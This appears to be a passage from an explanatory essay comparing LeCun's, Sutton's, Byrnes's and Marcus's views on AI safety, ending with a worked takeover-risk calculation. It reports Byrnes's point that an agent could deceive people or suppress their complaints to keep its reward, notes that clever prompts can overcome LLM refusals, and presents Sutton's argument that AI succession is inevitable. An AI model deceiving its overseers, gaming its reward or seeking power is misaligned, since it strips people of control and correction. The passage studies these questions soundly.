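LeCun thinks his design would be safer than an LLM because some of the penalties that guide its planning could be guardrails. A kitchen robot, for example, might have a high penalty for moving its arm quickly while holding a knife near a person. LeCun argues that the robot could not choose that movement, whereas an LLM only has a trained tendency to refuse, which a clever prompt can sometimes overcome.

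The main objection is that a search for the lowest-cost plan also finds plans that the guardrail wrongly accepts. V-JEPA 2's planner considered 8,000 possible actions before each movement. If a tenth of them were harmful and the guardrail independently missed one harmful action in a thousand, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one would get through, and the planner would choose it if it had the lowest estimated cost. In a 2023 essay on LeCun's design, Byrnes also wrote that nobody knows how to write cost functions that cover everything people care about.

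Sutton does not regard losing control to AI as necessarily bad. He gave Patel a four-part argument that succession by AI, or by people enhanced with it, is inevitable:

- Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

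Sutton suggested that people could think of AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument but objected that they leave open what kind of future would follow. He said that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was being offered. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, which a takeover would not be.

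Silver and Sutton proposed in their joint paper that adjustable rewards, like those in their fitness example, would let people correct a bad goal gradually. If a system told to make paperclips began to use up too many resources, signs of human concern could change what it was rewarded for. In a reply published the same month, Byrnes objected that a capable agent could learn to control those signs, since deceiving people or making it hard for them to complain might earn as much reward as treating them well.

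Marcus also sees the unreliability of LLMs as a safety problem. A chatbot that can recite the rules of chess may still make an illegal move, so he sees little reason to trust it with a rule against harming people. With the symbolic system he prefers, someone would still have to define harm precisely enough for a program to check, and the system would have to recognise when the rule applies. In Anthropic's tests, a perfectly enforced ban on attacking real companies would have failed whenever the model misjudged whether a company was real.

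### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what these disagreements imply. Let p be the probability that LLMs are enough to reach AGI, a the risk of a takeover if they are, and b the risk from a successor that arrives after a delay. The total risk is

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a is 20%. The table shows the total for two values of p and two of b.

| | Safer successor (b = 10%) | More dangerous successor (b = 30%) |
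|---|---|---|
| p = 80% | 18% | 22% |
| p = 40% | 14% | 26% |

A lower p reduces the total if b is smaller than a, and raises it if b is larger. LeCun presumably thinks a and b are both close to zero, so p hardly changes his total. Byrnes expects LLMs to fall short, so most of his 90% must come from b. News that LLMs had stalled would reassure him only if he thought a was even higher than b.

The delay affects b. Suppose a successor built today would carry a 40% risk, and each year of preparation reduces that risk by a tenth. After d years,

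b = 40% × 0.9ᵈ

This falls below 20% after about six and a half years. With a ten-year delay, b is 14%, so a lower p reduces the total. But if LLMs speed up the search and shorten the delay to just under three years, as in the earlier example, b is about 30%. LLMs that fall short but still speed up the search could therefore leave people worse off than LLMs that reach AGI themselves. LLMs could also speed up safety research, which would make each year of preparation more valuable.

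The formula also leaves out the harm LLMs could do before a successor arrives. Suppose LLMs that fall short still have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as a takeover. With the ten-year delay, the risk if LLMs fall short then rises from 14% to about 18%, almost as high as the 20% if they succeed. Lowering p from 80% to 40% would then reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point. Preventing the earlier catastrophe would reduce it by about 2.6 points when p is 40%.
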